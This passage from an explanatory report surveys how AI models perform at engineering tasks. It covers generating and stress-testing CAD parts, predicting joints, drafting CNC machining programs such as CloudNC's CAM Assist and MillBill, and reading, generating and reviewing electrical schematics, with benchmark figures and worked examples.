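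Vague prompts hurt the results even more. The models passed one of 60 attempts with the least detailed prompts, and only 20 of 60 with detailed ones. A request for "a bracket for a 20 kg shelf" leaves the model to guess the arm's length and thickness, the bolts and the metal. The result probably exaggerates how bad the parts were, because a sound bracket with a 120 mm arm would fail a check that expects 100 mm. Many customers would be happy with that bracket, but not one whose shelf is 100 mm deep.

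### Parts in the August paper

In the August paper, the models received a written brief, usually with two pictures, and one named dimension that had to remain adjustable. The researchers took 159 parts from BenchCAD and 141 from a public collection of Autodesk Fusion designs. The table gives success rates for five of the eight models. The last column covers only cases that had a comparable reference simulation.

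| Model | Valid solid | Meets the brief | Survives changed dimension | Correct edit | Matches reference stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58 | 28 | 41 | 67 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53 | 30 | 40 | 72 | 46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53 | 24 | 41 | 67 | 35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41 | 22 | 32 | 70 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13 | 5 | 6 | 62 | 37 |

Across the eight models, 1,030 of 2,400 programs produced a valid solid, and 432 of those met the brief. More programs passed the changed-dimension test than met the brief, so the table evidently scores these stages separately, although according to the paper's supplement a part must pass them in order. For example, a part can be too long overall and still have one dimension that adjusts correctly.

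The conditions were harsh, since each model had one attempt, could not run its code, and had its reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. Some briefs, which an AI model helped to write, were also odd. For example, one specifies a plain solid cylinder, which has no holes, but requires the designer to preserve its hole locations.

To meet the brief, a part needs the right overall size and round holes of the right number, diameter, depth and position. It also has to pass three manufacturability limits where they apply: walls at least 1 mm thick, holes at least 2 mm wide, and holes no deeper than eight times their diameter. Thin walls flex away from the cutter, and long thin drills wander and snap. The bolt plate's 9 mm holes pass, but a 1.2 mm hole through the same 10 mm plate would fail on both width and depth. These limits are only a first screen because they don't cover tolerances, surface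 finish or tool access.

The dimension-change test caught faults that a single picture would not show. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a program with a named value for a chamfer, and the part it produced met the brief. The researchers then rebuilt the part with six different chamfer values and got the same solid each time, so the named value had no effect.

The models showed a similar weakness when editing the Fusion parts. They made the change correctly in 247 of 248 cases when the original designer had added a separate body. They succeeded in only 40 to 46 per cent of cases when later steps had joined or cut existing solids, or when the design had several bodies, probably because other geometry depended on the feature they were changing.

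### Comparing stress with a reference part

Hand formulas work for a straight arm but not for most real shapes. Finite element analysis (FEA) divides a part into thousands of small elements and computes how each one deforms under load. The August paper used CalculiX, a free FEA program, on 164 of the parts. For each one, it held and loaded the generated part and the reference part in the same way. The generated part then had to meet two conditions:

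- Its stress had to stay below 125 MPa, half the assumed yield strength of 250 MPa.
- Under a load applied to a surface, its stress and movement had to be between 0.8 and 1.25 times those of the reference part.

The second condition is stricter than it looks because movement depends on the cube of the thickness. A copy of the 6 mm shelf bracket passes only if its arm is between about 5.6 and 6.4 mm thick. A 7 mm arm fails, although it is stronger. The test therefore measures whether the model built the intended part, so a low score doesn't mean the parts would break.

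In one example, the model had to make the radius of a flange adjustable, but its program also tied the base of a cone and the ring of bolt holes to that radius. At the smallest radius, the stress in the generated part was 3.43 MPa, about three times the 1.15 MPa in the reference part. Neither part was close to breaking, but a designer who changed the radius would have moved the bolt holes without meaning to.

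About a third of the 1,809 simulation attempts passed. In 573 attempts, the simulation failed before the calculation began because the software could not divide the part into elements or find the surface to hold or load. In another 554, the calculation finished, but the part exceeded a limit or differed too much from the reference. The solver, CalculiX, failed only five times. A finished simulation is therefore weak evidence that the part is acceptable. Models that produced more valid solids got more parts as far as the simulation, but they were no better at matching the reference.

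### Joining two parts

The August paper's other track tests whether a model can work out how two parts fit together. The model receives both parts, pictures of them and a numbered list of their faces and edges. It must name the type of joint, such as a hinge or a slider, and pick the face or edge on each part where they meet. It then gives the joint's position and direction, and a simulator checks that the parts move as they should and in no other way.

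The researchers kept 30 of the 150 pairs for developing the test and scored the eight models on the other 120, for a total of 960 attempts. The models' first choice had the right pair of faces or edges in 542 attempts, but only 143 of those also had the right joint type and matched each face to the correct part. Everything was right in 110 attempts, or 11.5 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 19 of 120.

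The models usually found roughly where two parts touch but not how they move. They did best on hinges, where a shaft in a round hole leaves little doubt about the motion. None of them recognised any of the six pin-slot joints, in which a pin both turns and slides along a slot. A model that detects only the turning labels the joint a hinge, and a mechanism built with a hinge there would lock.

Rigid joints were harder than they sound, because two blocks can often be bolted together on several faces. The test accepts only the faces the original designers used, and the researchers acknowledge that their records don't list every workable joint, so some answers marked wrong may have been usable.

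### Screws and gearboxes that have to work

*CAD-bench*, the test in which agents built gearboxes that mostly didn't turn, measures function directly. Each part has its own checking programs. For a small socket-head screw, they measure the head, the socket for the key, and the thread's pitch and direction. For a gearbox, they run a simulation in which the parts can turn and collide.

The 17 tasks fall into four groups, and the harder groups count for more. The four mechanisms make up 40 per cent of the total. *CAD-bench* reports these averages, in per cent:

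| Group | Models writing code in one attempt | Agents that can run their code |
|---|---|---|
| Simple solids | 93 | 91 |
| Brackets and plates | 75 | 85 |
| Flanges, gears and screws | 59 | 76 |
| Gearboxes and a matching bolt and nut | 4 | 14 |

GPT-5.4 mini in OpenAI's Codex harness had the best total, 68 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best without tools, 60 per cent. Agents produced a bolt and nut that built without errors in 94 per cent of attempts, but their average score on that task was only 7 per cent. Running the code helps a lot with holes and dimensions, which a script can measure, but much less with threads and gear teeth, which have to work together.

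The researchers tested their scoring on parts with deliberate faults. A flange with no bolt holes got 0.18. A solid bar in place of a pair of gears got 0, since it can't turn. But a flange whose ring of bolt holes was 1 mm too small still got 0.80, though it might not fit the part it bolts to.

The simulator treats every part as perfectly rigid. A gearbox can turn smoothly in it and still strip its teeth under load.

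### Making a part lighter

Engineering Bench's *Who grades the CAD models?* describes a test with six levels: building a part, placing holes, withstanding a load, repairing a failing design, optimising a design and working with assemblies. The surface of each part must match the target closely, and a CalculiX simulation must give a safety factor of at least 1.5 for steel with a yield strength of 250 MPa. The dimensions and loads change on every run, so a model can't memorise the answers. As of September 2026, no model had passed the optimisation or assembly level.

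Both conditions are necessary. Suppose the target is a shelf bracket with a 4.5 mm arm and a safety factor of 1.7. A bracket with a 4.1 mm arm is close enough in shape, since the permitted average difference is about 0.7 mm, but its safety factor is only 1.4.

Optimisation is harder because there is no finished shape to copy. An arm of constant thickness needs to be at least 4.24 mm thick to reach a safety factor of 1.5. An engineer can save steel by thinning the arm towards the tip, since the load bends it most at the wall and hardly at all near the tip. If the thickness tapers evenly from 4.24 mm at the wall to half that at the tip, the arm contains a quarter less steel and its maximum stress stays the same. A model that only tries reducing a uniform thickness will never find this design.

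Engineering Bench sells evaluations to companies that build such models, so it benefits commercially from having levels that nobody has passed. Other evidence suggests that agents can optimise a part when the goal is clear. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) gave a general AI model up to 15 simulations to reduce one measure of strain in a magnesium stent, a tube that holds a blood vessel open. The agent changed about 1,650 values in the stent's CAD model and cut the strain by a third, for $19 in model costs. Tosca, an industrial optimisation program, cut it by a tenth from the same starting design. The agent had an existing stent and one number to lower, which is easier than starting from a written request.

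Nobody seems to have published scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 on CADEngBench or *CAD-bench*. Stevenson reported a high BenchCAD score for Fable 5.2 in November, but that score comes from rebuilding parts and wiring boards, which did not involve putting loads on them. The nearest recent evidence is Wu's December test, in which the best agent scored 75 per cent. That is much higher than the August paper's results, but Wu's agents could run simulations as they worked.

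### Loads that the simulation leaves out

All of these calculations depend on the load, so a correct simulation can still mislead if it uses the wrong one. The 6 mm shelf bracket has a safety factor of 3 with 20 kg on it, but if someone weighing 60 kg leans on the tip, the stress reaches 250 MPa and the arm is about to bend permanently.

Repeated loading can also crack metal at a stress well below its yield strength, which is called fatigue. A sharp inside corner can easily double the local stress, so the 5 mm arm, at 120 MPa, might reach 240 MPa there. Under a steady load that may do no harm, but in a van on rough roads a crack could start in the corner. The August paper's simulations wouldn't detect fatigue because they apply each load only once. They also ignore the most highly stressed 5 per cent of points in the part. This is sensible because the calculation often produces false spikes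 at single points, but it can also exclude a sharp corner. The researchers list buckling, heat and contact between parts among the other effects they leave out.

In most of these tests, a person or a fixed program chose the load, but in *MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, 2026) an AI agent chose it. Given only a few words, such as "a park bench", Claude Opus 5.5 decided how people use the object, where to hold it, what force to apply and what each part is made of. For the bench, it fixed the four feet and loaded the seat and backrest. A script then estimated the stress with much the same lever calculation as for the shelf bracket, and the agent compared this estimate with the full simulation. The agent completed 50 objects, averaging 6.5 minutes and $1.30 each.

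Whether its choices were right is less certain, because no one with engineering training graded them. The graders were two panels of AI reviewers, one using Claude and the other GPT-6 Astra, and they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Both panels gave high marks to the supports and loads for 24 of the 50 objects and to the materials for 19. The much cheaper Sonnet 5.5 did about as well, with 26 and 18. Across the models tested, both panels gave the materials a low mark in 12 cases, 10 of them for objects with soft parts.

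## Machining: from a part model to tool paths

AI software can now draft much of the program that cuts a part out of metal, but one wrong setting in that program can break the cutter or ruin the part. CADEngBench's limits on walls and holes test only whether a shop could machine the part. A CAM (computer-aided manufacturing) programmer works out how to machine it and produces G-code, the instructions the machine tool runs.

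### What the programmer decides

The programmer first decides how to hold the part. For the bolt plate, a vice could grip the bottom 4 mm of a blank 15 mm thick, leaving the top and all four sides free. After cutting those, the machinist turns the plate over and mills away the strip that the jaws held.

The programmer then chooses the tools and their order. A wide cutter flattens the top, a 10 mm cutter trims the sides, and a short, stiff drill marks the centre of each hole so that the longer 9 mm drill doesn't wander. The last tool removes sharp edges. The programmer also sets speeds and plans the paths, including whether the cutter enters from the side or plunges into solid metal.

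CAM software then turns these choices into G-code. The lines below drill the two front holes, measuring from the front left corner of the plate's finished top:

| G-code | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| G21 | Reads all numbers as millimetres |
| S880 M3 | Turns the spindle at 880 revolutions per minute |
| G0 X10 Y10 | Moves at full speed to a point above the front left hole |
| G0 Z5 | Drops at full speed to 5 mm above the plate |
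| G1 Z-13 F130 | Drills to a depth of 13 mm at 130 mm per minute |
| G0 Z5 | Lifts the drill clear |
| G0 X90 | Moves at full speed to the front right hole |

If the line that lifts the drill is missing, the machine drags the drill sideways through the steel at full speed. If the first line is G20, which sets the units to inches, a command meant to drill 13 mm deep drills 330 mm deep. The machine runs either program unless it reaches the end of its travel first.

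### Feed, ridges and bending

Errors in the settings are harder to see than a missing line. The feed rate, the speed at which the cutter advances, comes from a short formula:

feed rate = spindle speed × number of cutting edges × thickness of metal each edge removes

A 10 mm carbide cutter with four edges might run at 3,820 revolutions per minute in ordinary steel and take 0.05 mm per edge. The feed rate is then 3,820 × 4 × 0.05 = 764 mm per minute.

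| Mistake | Metal per edge | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 mm | A clean cut |
| The cutter in the machine has two edges | 0.10 mm | Rough surface, possibly a broken cutter |
| Feed rate ten times too high | 0.50 mm | The cutter snaps |
| Feed rate ten times too low | 0.005 mm | The edges rub, overheat and wear out |

A reviewer is least likely to notice the two-edged cutter, because 764 is an ordinary feed rate and the program contains no error. Doubling the chip thickness raises the force on each edge by roughly 70 per cent.

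Curved surfaces need a cutter with a ball-shaped end, which leaves a small ridge between neighbouring passes. The height of the ridge depends on the stepover, the distance between passes:

ridge height = stepover² ÷ (8 × radius of the ball)

With a 6 mm cutter (3 mm radius) and a stepover of 0.5 mm, the ridges are 0.01 mm high, which is smooth enough for many purposes. At 1 mm they are 0.04 mm high, and at 2 mm they are 0.17 mm high, which a fingertip can easily feel. Using the diameter instead of the radius in the formula gives a stepover that looks reasonable but leaves ridges twice as high as intended.

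The cutter also bends like a rod fixed at one end, so its deflection grows with the cube of its overhang, the length that sticks out of the holder. Treated as a solid carbide rod, the 10 mm cutter deflects about 0.006 mm at an overhang of 30 mm and 0.05 mm at 60 mm under a sideways force of 200 newtons on its tip. If a machinist pulls the cutter out to 60 mm to clear a clamp, the same G-code leaves extra metal on the plate's sides. Lighter cuts would reduce the error, but the program was calculated for the shorter overhang.

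### What CAM Assist proposes

Several CAM vendors now sell AI assistants. Many mainly answer questions about the software, but CAM Assist, from the London company CloudNC, drafts the machining program. According to Fortune (2025), CAM Assist divides the work into about 30 smaller problems, each with its own small AI model, and combines these models with conventional software. It tries hundreds or thousands of ways to make the part.

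The software produces a set of operations with tools, speeds, feeds and tool paths, and estimates the machining time. According to CloudNC's *What is a CAM copilot?* (2026), it works with Autodesk Fusion, Mastercam, Siemens NX and other CAM programs. It can draft a complete first version for many simpler parts, but it does only part of the work on complex jobs. Cutting Tool Engineering's *AI solution accelerates CAM programming* (2025) reports that version 2.0 covers milling in three directions and milling with the part tilted to fixed angles, and that users can edit the operations before accepting the tool paths.

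The programmer still reviews, adjusts and simulates the result. Theo Saville, CloudNC's chief executive, argues in *Why we don't automate CAM programming* (2026) that somebody has to decide whether machining time, surface finish, tool life or risk matters most on a given job, and to notice when the metal on the bench doesn't match the CAD model. On the bolt plate, a programmer might accept the proposed drilling sequence but change the order of the cuts because the shop's vice grips only 2 mm.

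CloudNC advertises that the software completes "up to 80%" of a program in minutes, but drafting 80 per cent of a program doesn't save 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a program takes four hours to write by hand. If the remaining fifth takes 48 minutes and checking the draft takes an hour, the software saves a little over half the time. The remaining fifth may well take longer, since it probably includes the most awkward cuts.

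CloudNC also says more than 1,000 machine shops use its tools, several hundred of them in the United States (Dina, 2026, *CloudNC raises $20M to expand its AI machining tools*).

### What users outside the company found

There is little independent evidence of how well CAM Assist works, and nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of how much time it saves in a working shop. In *Cutting Part Programming Times Through AI*, early users told Modern Machine Shop that it made them less dependent on knowledge that only experienced colleagues had, and that it could help train new programmers.

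In the most detailed outside test, which was about learning, Lesser and Ghazinejad (2026) split students at the University of California, San Diego, into a group that used CAM Assist inside Fusion and a group that built tool paths by hand in the same program. According to *Impact of AI-assisted Computer-Aided Manufacturing Interfaces on Engineering Students' CNC Programming Skills*, both groups machined real parts and mostly earned top marks for proficiency on the first two.

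The students then looked for mistakes in two prepared machining programs containing about 26 errors and inefficiencies in total. The CAM Assist group found seven on average and the other group 4.5, while the best student found only half. The researchers suggest that the CAM Assist group did better because its training included a lot of practice correcting the AI's mistakes, which also means that the software's drafts regularly needed correcting. The CAM Assist group proposed six changes that would have made the program worse, while the other group proposed one, and the CAM Assist group's scores varied much more. The study is still in progress and its group sizes aren't reported, so the difference in averages could be partly chance.

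Both groups most often found collisions between the tool holder and the part, which the simulation flags automatically. They rarely noticed missing features, even when a hole plainly did not go all the way through. A missing cut is a likely fault in a drafted program, and a reviewer who only reads the list of operations will not find it.

### Language models that write G-code

A general language model can also write G-code directly. *GLLM* (2025) fine-tuned open models to turn plain instructions into G-code and correct their own output. In *Large language models for G-code generation in CNC machining* (2025), Šket, Potočnik and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to write G-code for machining a 150 mm cube. The cube needed a flat top, four 16 mm holes near the corners and a 12 mm hole through the centre with a wider recess at the top.

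GPT-3.5 never produced a fully working program. Its best attempt drove the tool into the part, ran an arc in the wrong direction and left some of the milling undone. GPT-4o's program produced the right shape when the researchers simulated it in Siemens NX. They also planted three errors in a correct program: a missing command to start the spindle, a full-speed move into the metal, and a spindle speed of 716,000 revolutions per minute instead of 7,160. GPT-3.5 reported that the program had no errors, while GPT-4o found and fixed all three.

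Even the successful program might not drill a straight hole on a real machine. Below the recess, the 12 mm hole is 125 mm deep, which is more than ten times its diameter and over CADEngBench's limit. The simulation would not show this problem, because its drill goes straight down at any depth.

*MillBill* (2026) tested newer models on 100 parts from GrabCAD, a public library of CAD models. Each system received the part, a blank and the material, and had to produce G-code. A simulator cut the blank and measured how much of the part's surface was within 0.1 mm of the design. In the paper's own system, also called MillBill, the language model only chooses operations, tools and cutting settings. Fixed software calculates every path, simulates the cut and reports errors back, and the system keeps the best of up to three attempts. The competing models read the CAD file and wrote their own geometry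 and G-code.

| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Cut too deep | Metal left on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 0.54% | 2.1% |
| MillBill without a language model | 97.0% | 0.77% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra writing its own code | 94.3% | 1.50% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 writing its own code | 83.0% | 4.76% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B writing its own code | 7.9% | 38.99% | 53.5% |

Qwen alone scored lower than the uncut blanks would have, at 10.6 per cent. Inside MillBill, the same model scored 97.4 per cent, but the fixed software scored nearly as high without it. The middle column matters most to a shop, because a machinist can remove leftover metal with another pass but can't put metal back.

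The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is less one-sided than it appears in the table. GPT-6 Astra had a budget of $2 per part and no feedback from the simulator, while MillBill could revise its work. With only one attempt, MillBill scored 95.6 per cent. At a tighter tolerance of 0.05 mm, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than MillBill, 90.2 per cent against 89.3.

One part, with only 1.1 per cent of its surface within tolerance, lowered GPT-6 Astra's average by about a point. The models that wrote their own code went wrong mainly when they cut a part from the side, because they had to convert every coordinate to the part's new position. They also made errors in tool offsets, the corrections for each cutter's size. On the bolt plate, forgetting the 10 mm cutter's 5 mm radius would take 5 mm too much off each of the four sides, leaving a plate of 90 × 40 mm instead of 100 × 50 mm.

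Some programs cut into the part while removing burrs, the sharp slivers that machining leaves along edges. MillBill's first attempt at one part did this too, cutting too deep over 7.5 per cent of the surface. The model deleted the deburring step, and the score rose from 92.5 to 99.9 per cent. The simulation doesn't model burrs, so the score doesn't account for any hand filing the real part might need. The program had also skipped a planned step for rounding the inside corners, because the software couldn't carry it out.

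In *Can I use ChatGPT for generating G-code?* (2026), CloudNC warns that ChatGPT cannot load a CAD model or check for collisions. GPT-6 Astra's results show that an AI that can run code can now load a CAD model, and it could in principle write a collision check as well. CloudNC's advice to check units, offsets and retract heights line by line still makes sense, as does its suggestion to have the AI leave placeholders for unknown values instead of guessing.

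### What a simulated cut leaves out

A simulation of the cut moves a model of the tool along the programmed path and removes the material it touches. It can reveal a cutter that digs into the part, a full-speed move through metal or a tool holder that hits a wall. However, it checks only the setup the user has entered. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) points out that a sound path can cause a collision after someone changes the clamps or the size of the blank. If the machinist swaps in a taller clamp without updating the model, the simulation won't show the cutter hitting it.

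| Fault in the shop | What a geometric simulation shows |
|---|---|
| Drill moves sideways before lifting | A gash in the plate |
| Cutter hits a clamp | A collision, if the model includes that clamp |
| Hole missing from the program | A missing hole, if someone compares the result with the design |
| Vice too loose | A correct plate |
| Cutter worn, or overhanging by 60 mm instead of 30 | A correct plate |
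| Wrong metal in the vice | A correct plate |

The tool path doesn't show whether the vice can hold the plate, and the simulation assumes the plate stays still at any feed rate. If the vice presses with 5,000 newtons and the friction coefficient is 0.2, its two jaws together resist a pull of up to 2,000 newtons. A cut that pulls with 1,500 newtons is safe. But if the wrong feed rate doubles the metal each cutting edge removes, the pull rises to about 2,500 newtons and the plate slips, perhaps into the cutter.

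The simulation also doesn't show whether the blank is the wrong metal. A program for aluminium might run the 10 mm cutter at 9,550 revolutions per minute, two and a half times the speed for steel. If somebody loads a steel blank of the same size, the simulated plate is identical, but the real cutter can burn out within minutes.

MillBill's simulator leaves out clamping, bending, vibration, wear and threads, and it doesn't check whether the tool holder hits anything. The 97.4 per cent therefore applies to the tool paths, not to finished metal parts. MillBill does cap spindle speed at the machine's maximum of 12,000 revolutions per minute, which would stop the planted 716,000, and it slows down any tool that overhangs by more than five times its diameter. It would slow the 10 mm cutter at 60 mm, but only if the program has the true overhang.

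Machinists therefore test a new program on the machine as well. CloudNC suggests an air cut, in which the tool follows its path above the metal. This can expose wrong units or a path in the wrong place, but it puts no load on the cutter or the vice. To test them under load, the machinist has to cut a first plate with a hand on the feed control, then measure it before starting the rest of the batch.

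## Reading and checking electrical schematics

AI models can name almost every symbol on a circuit schematic, but they often misread which symbols the lines connect. They do much better when they receive the connections as text. A schematic can pass the standard automatic checks and still describe the wrong circuit, because those checks ignore much of what makes a circuit work.

### A regulator and two resistors

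Suppose the bolt plate carries a small sensor next to its lamp. The sensor needs 3.3 V and burns out above 3.6 V, but the only supply is 5 V. A voltage regulator lowers the voltage, and two resistors set the level. The regulator adjusts its output until its feedback pin is at 1.1 V. Resistor R1 joins the output to the feedback pin, and R2 joins the feedback pin to ground, so the pin receives a fixed fraction of the output:

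output = 1.1 V × (1 + R1 ÷ R2)

With 20 kΩ for R1 and 10 kΩ for R2, the output is 1.1 × 3 = 3.3 V. Leaving out the capacitors that a real regulator also needs, the netlist has four entries:

- **Supply:** the 5 V terminal and the regulator's input pin.
- **Output:** the regulator's output pin, the first pin of R1 and the sensor's power pin.
- **Feedback:** the regulator's feedback pin, the second pin of R1 and the first pin of R2.
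- **Ground:** the supply's negative terminal, the regulator's ground pin, the second pin of R2 and the sensor's ground pin.

*PCBnet* (Huang, Gao et al., 2026) defines a schematic as a graph, which is a set of points and the links between them. The points are pins and the links are electrical connections. Moving a symbol leaves the graph unchanged, and so does replacing a long line with the same label at both ends. *SINA* (2026), which presents a program that converts schematic images into netlists, therefore checks the results by testing whether two graphs have the same links, regardless of layout.

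However, a single dot can change the graph, because crossing lines connect only if a dot marks the crossing. Suppose the feedback wire crosses the line between R1 and R2 and continues to a test point, a pad for a meter probe. Without the dot, the feedback pin connects only to the test point, and the regulator can no longer sense its output.

| Change to the schematic | Output | Ordinary electrical rule check |
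|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 V | Passes |
| R1 and R2 swapped | 1.65 V | Passes |
| R1 is 200 kΩ instead of 20 kΩ | Almost 5 V | Passes |
| R2 goes to the output instead of ground | 1.1 V | Passes |
| Dot missing where the wires cross | Probably almost 5 V | Passes |
| No wire on the feedback pin | Probably almost 5 V | Reports an unconnected pin |

The formula gives 23.1 V in the third row, but this type of regulator can't output more than its supply voltage. Its output would be almost 5 V, which is still enough to destroy the sensor.

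### Naming symbols and tracing wires

Tests on schematic images show that reading and checking schematics are very different skills. In *Circuit-MLLM*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about schematics of analogue, digital and mixed circuits. They also trained their own small model, Circuit-MLLM, on separate images from the same collection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

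| Task | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Circuit-MLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the type of a component | 96 | 95 | 97 |
| Count all the components | 44 | 45 | 76 |
| Judge a connection | 61 | 57 | 73 |
| List every part connected to a given one | 30 | 25 | 57 |

The last row counts a list as correct only if it includes every part and no extra ones. Circuit-MLLM's score on that task fell from 76 per cent on the easiest circuits to 29 per cent on the hardest, which have more components and more connections to trace.

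GPT-4o judged connections less accurately at every level of difficulty when it cropped and enlarged the relevant regions and looked at them again. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the cropping, which cuts long wires into pieces. Models also did worse on the mechanical drawings in LED-BENCH when they chose regions to reread.

Huang and colleagues tested the full conversion of schematic images to netlists. They collected more than 300 real board designs, rendered each schematic as an image and took the correct netlist from the original design file. Their own program uses separate networks to find the components, wires and text, and fixed code links each pin to any wire close enough to touch it. A language model then corrects doubtful labels, because misreading a "1" as an "l" in one of two matching labels breaks the connection between them.

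| System | Finding components | Pin-to-pin connections recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised program | 95% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% | 8% |

The general models' component scores are far below the roughly 95 per cent in the previous table, though the two tests use different schematics and measures. They scored only around 30 per cent even when Huang and colleagues gave them cropped pictures of the components, and on whole schematics they often failed to locate individual components. The specialised program had the advantage of being trained on similar schematics. Even so, its netlists need checking, because if its errors are independent, it gets a circuit with ten connections entirely right less than one time in five.

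Progress on finding components was slow until early 2026. *SPARC* (2026) reports scores of 47.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 51.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 54.4 for Sonnet 4.6. These tests did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well do better, since newer models improved so much on mechanical drawings.

### The same circuit as text

*PCB-QA* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) contains 480 yes-or-no questions about eight open-source boards with 25 to 262 components. A third are about connections, a third require the components' datasheets (the manufacturers' documents on pins, limits and recommended circuits), and a third require a simulation. In a test on a quarter of the questions, the small model GPT-5.4 Nano answered 43 per cent correctly from a PDF of the schematic, 55 per cent from the design program's exported files, and 88 per cent from a tidier text version of the connections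 and simulation results.

The published scores imply that yes was the right answer to about two thirds of the questions, so a model that always answered yes would have scored higher than 43 per cent. Part of the comparison is unfair, though, because the PDF contains no simulation results. On the connection questions, which can be answered from the PDF, the model scored 57 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93 per cent on all 480 questions with the tidier text, so an engineer who wants an AI model's opinion on a circuit should send the netlist.

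### What an electrical rule check catches

An electrical rule check (ERC) looks for faults such as unconnected pins and short circuits. It catches only the last fault in the regulator table, because every pin in the other rows still has a legal connection. To catch the other faults, a checker needs the regulator's formula and the sensor's voltage limit, which are in their datasheets.

In larger circuits too, an electrical rule check (ERC) can confirm that a microcontroller's reset pin is connected, but not that it goes to the reset circuit the datasheet specifies (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, *DRCY*, 2026). According to Evertiq's *E-Sharp lanserar verktyg som granskar kretskortsdesign mot databladen* (2026), a single character in a part number can reverse a circuit's fail-safe state, the condition it falls back to when something goes wrong.

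A schematic can be wired correctly and still have the wrong component values or ratings. *From Natural Language to Real Schematics* (2026) describes a power converter in which a language model picked a 10 Ω resistor where the design needed 10 mΩ. At 1 amp, the wrong part would drop 10 V instead of 0.01 V. The model also put a capacitor rated for 10 V on a 36 V supply.

An ERC can also be too strict. *PCBSchemaGen* (2026) compared a fixed checker with a senior designer's blind judgement on 300 generated designs. The checker wrongly rejected four, three of them at the ERC stage.

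### pcbGPT: from a request to a schematic

King, Kehrberg and colleagues (2026), in *pcbGPT*, try to fill this gap with a second check based on datasheets. Their system turns a written request into an editable KiCad schematic. For the sensor's power supply, it would work like this:

1. The model searches KiCad's parts library for a regulator and gets back its exact name and pins, so it doesn't have to rely on memory.
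2. A tool finds the regulator's datasheet and summarises the pins, the supporting parts and the rules for choosing their values. If that fails, it reports the part as unavailable, and the model can choose another.
3. The model writes the circuit as a short Python program that names each part, its value and its connections.
4. Fixed code runs the program and an ERC. If the program refers to a pin that doesn't exist, the error message lists the valid ones.
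5. A model compares the circuit with the request and the datasheet summaries, looking for missing parts, swapped signals and wrong voltages.
6. Any problem goes back to the first model, which revises the program until it passes or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The researchers tested this on 20 requests, ranging from a filter with two components to a data logger with 34. Four models each tried every request five times. A run passed only if the circuit matched a reference design, although the comparison allowed optional parts and interchangeable pins. GPT-5.3-Codex did best, passing 90 per cent of its runs overall and 72 per cent on the hardest tasks. GPT-5.1 passed 60 per cent overall.

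A human expert also judged all 400 circuits and disagreed with the automatic comparison on only ten, which the comparison failed and the expert accepted. This makes the pass rates fairly trustworthy, though nobody built the circuits.

The similarity scores are a poor guide to whether a circuit works. Correct components count for 40 per cent of the score, connections for 40 per cent and component values for 20 per cent. One wrong resistor value in a 23-part circuit therefore lowers the score only to 0.99, even if it destroys a chip. GPT-5.3-Codex's circuits for a 23-part USB-connected sensor averaged 0.99, but only one in five passed.

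The expert rejected 115 circuits, eight of them from GPT-5.3-Codex. Many had more than one kind of fault:

- 59 per cent had a missing, unnecessary or wrong kind of supporting component.
- 40 per cent had wrong connections between parts of the system, such as swapped data lines.
- 34 per cent had a supporting component with the wrong value.
- 27 per cent had the wrong arrangement around a part.
- 23 per cent had a part with the wrong settings.

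King and colleagues list wrong feedback resistors among the typical errors, the same fault as in the regulator table. A 12 V to 5 V converter failed in 13 of 20 runs, and eight of those runs had wrong values. The system revises each circuit until its checks pass or it runs out of rounds, so many of the faulty circuits had probably passed both checks. The same model wrote and checked the circuit in each run, so if it misunderstood a datasheet, it could repeat the mistake when checking.

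The requests were also more precise than many real ones, because they gave the exact names of the connections the circuit had to expose and often specified the main parts. With a vaguer request, the model has to make more assumptions. Electronic Specifier's *AI schematic generation shifts the engineering bottleneck to verification* gives the example of a design whose storage can't be judged adequate until someone specifies how long it must record and in what encoding.

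Performance also depends on the format in which a model writes the circuit. In *SchGen* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash's pass rate rose from 74.8 to 90.4 per cent when it wrote a more meaningful kind of code instead of KiCad's own file format, but its netlists were still only 66 to 70 per cent accurate.

### AI reviewers and false alarms

Several companies now sell AI systems that review schematics people have drawn. In Electronic Design's *Can AI Really Review a Schematic?* (2026), Daniel Rhodin argues that generative AI becomes an engineering tool only when an engineer can trace every conclusion to its evidence, including the schematic and the parts list. Rhodin has a commercial interest in this argument because he runs the Swedish company E-Sharp, which sells a review tool called Probe that works this way. According to Evertiq, Probe links each finding to a line in a datasheet, a net or a position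 on the board, and gives no answer when it lacks evidence.

An engineer can confirm or reject a specific finding, such as "R1 is 200 kΩ, and the datasheet's formula then gives 23.1 V", in a minute, while "Check the feedback resistors" leaves them to redo the work. But a link to a datasheet doesn't show how many faults the tool missed, and Evertiq's article gives no measured accuracy.

Dumont and colleagues work for AllSpice, which sells the schematic reviewer DRCY. DRCY divides a schematic into groups, such as a regulator and its resistors, and fetches the datasheets. Several copies of a model then review each group, and another model reconciles their findings. Reviewing a ten-page schematic takes less than 20 minutes. Dumont and colleagues' paper reports no rates of missed faults or false alarms. AllSpice's *Using AI in schematic design reviews* (2026) presents DRCY as a first reviewer that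 does not replace the engineer's judgement.

Diode Computers' AI reviewer won the $1,000 prize in a public challenge from comma.ai to find deliberate faults in a circuit tester's schematic, board layout and software. Nasheed Ur Rehman, who heads a Diode engineering team, says it found 22 bugs, while a caption in the same article gives 24. The article doesn't include the number of faults comma.ai planted, so the miss rate can't be calculated from it. Ur Rehman warns that a bad AI reviewer is worse than none, because engineers then have to review its findings.

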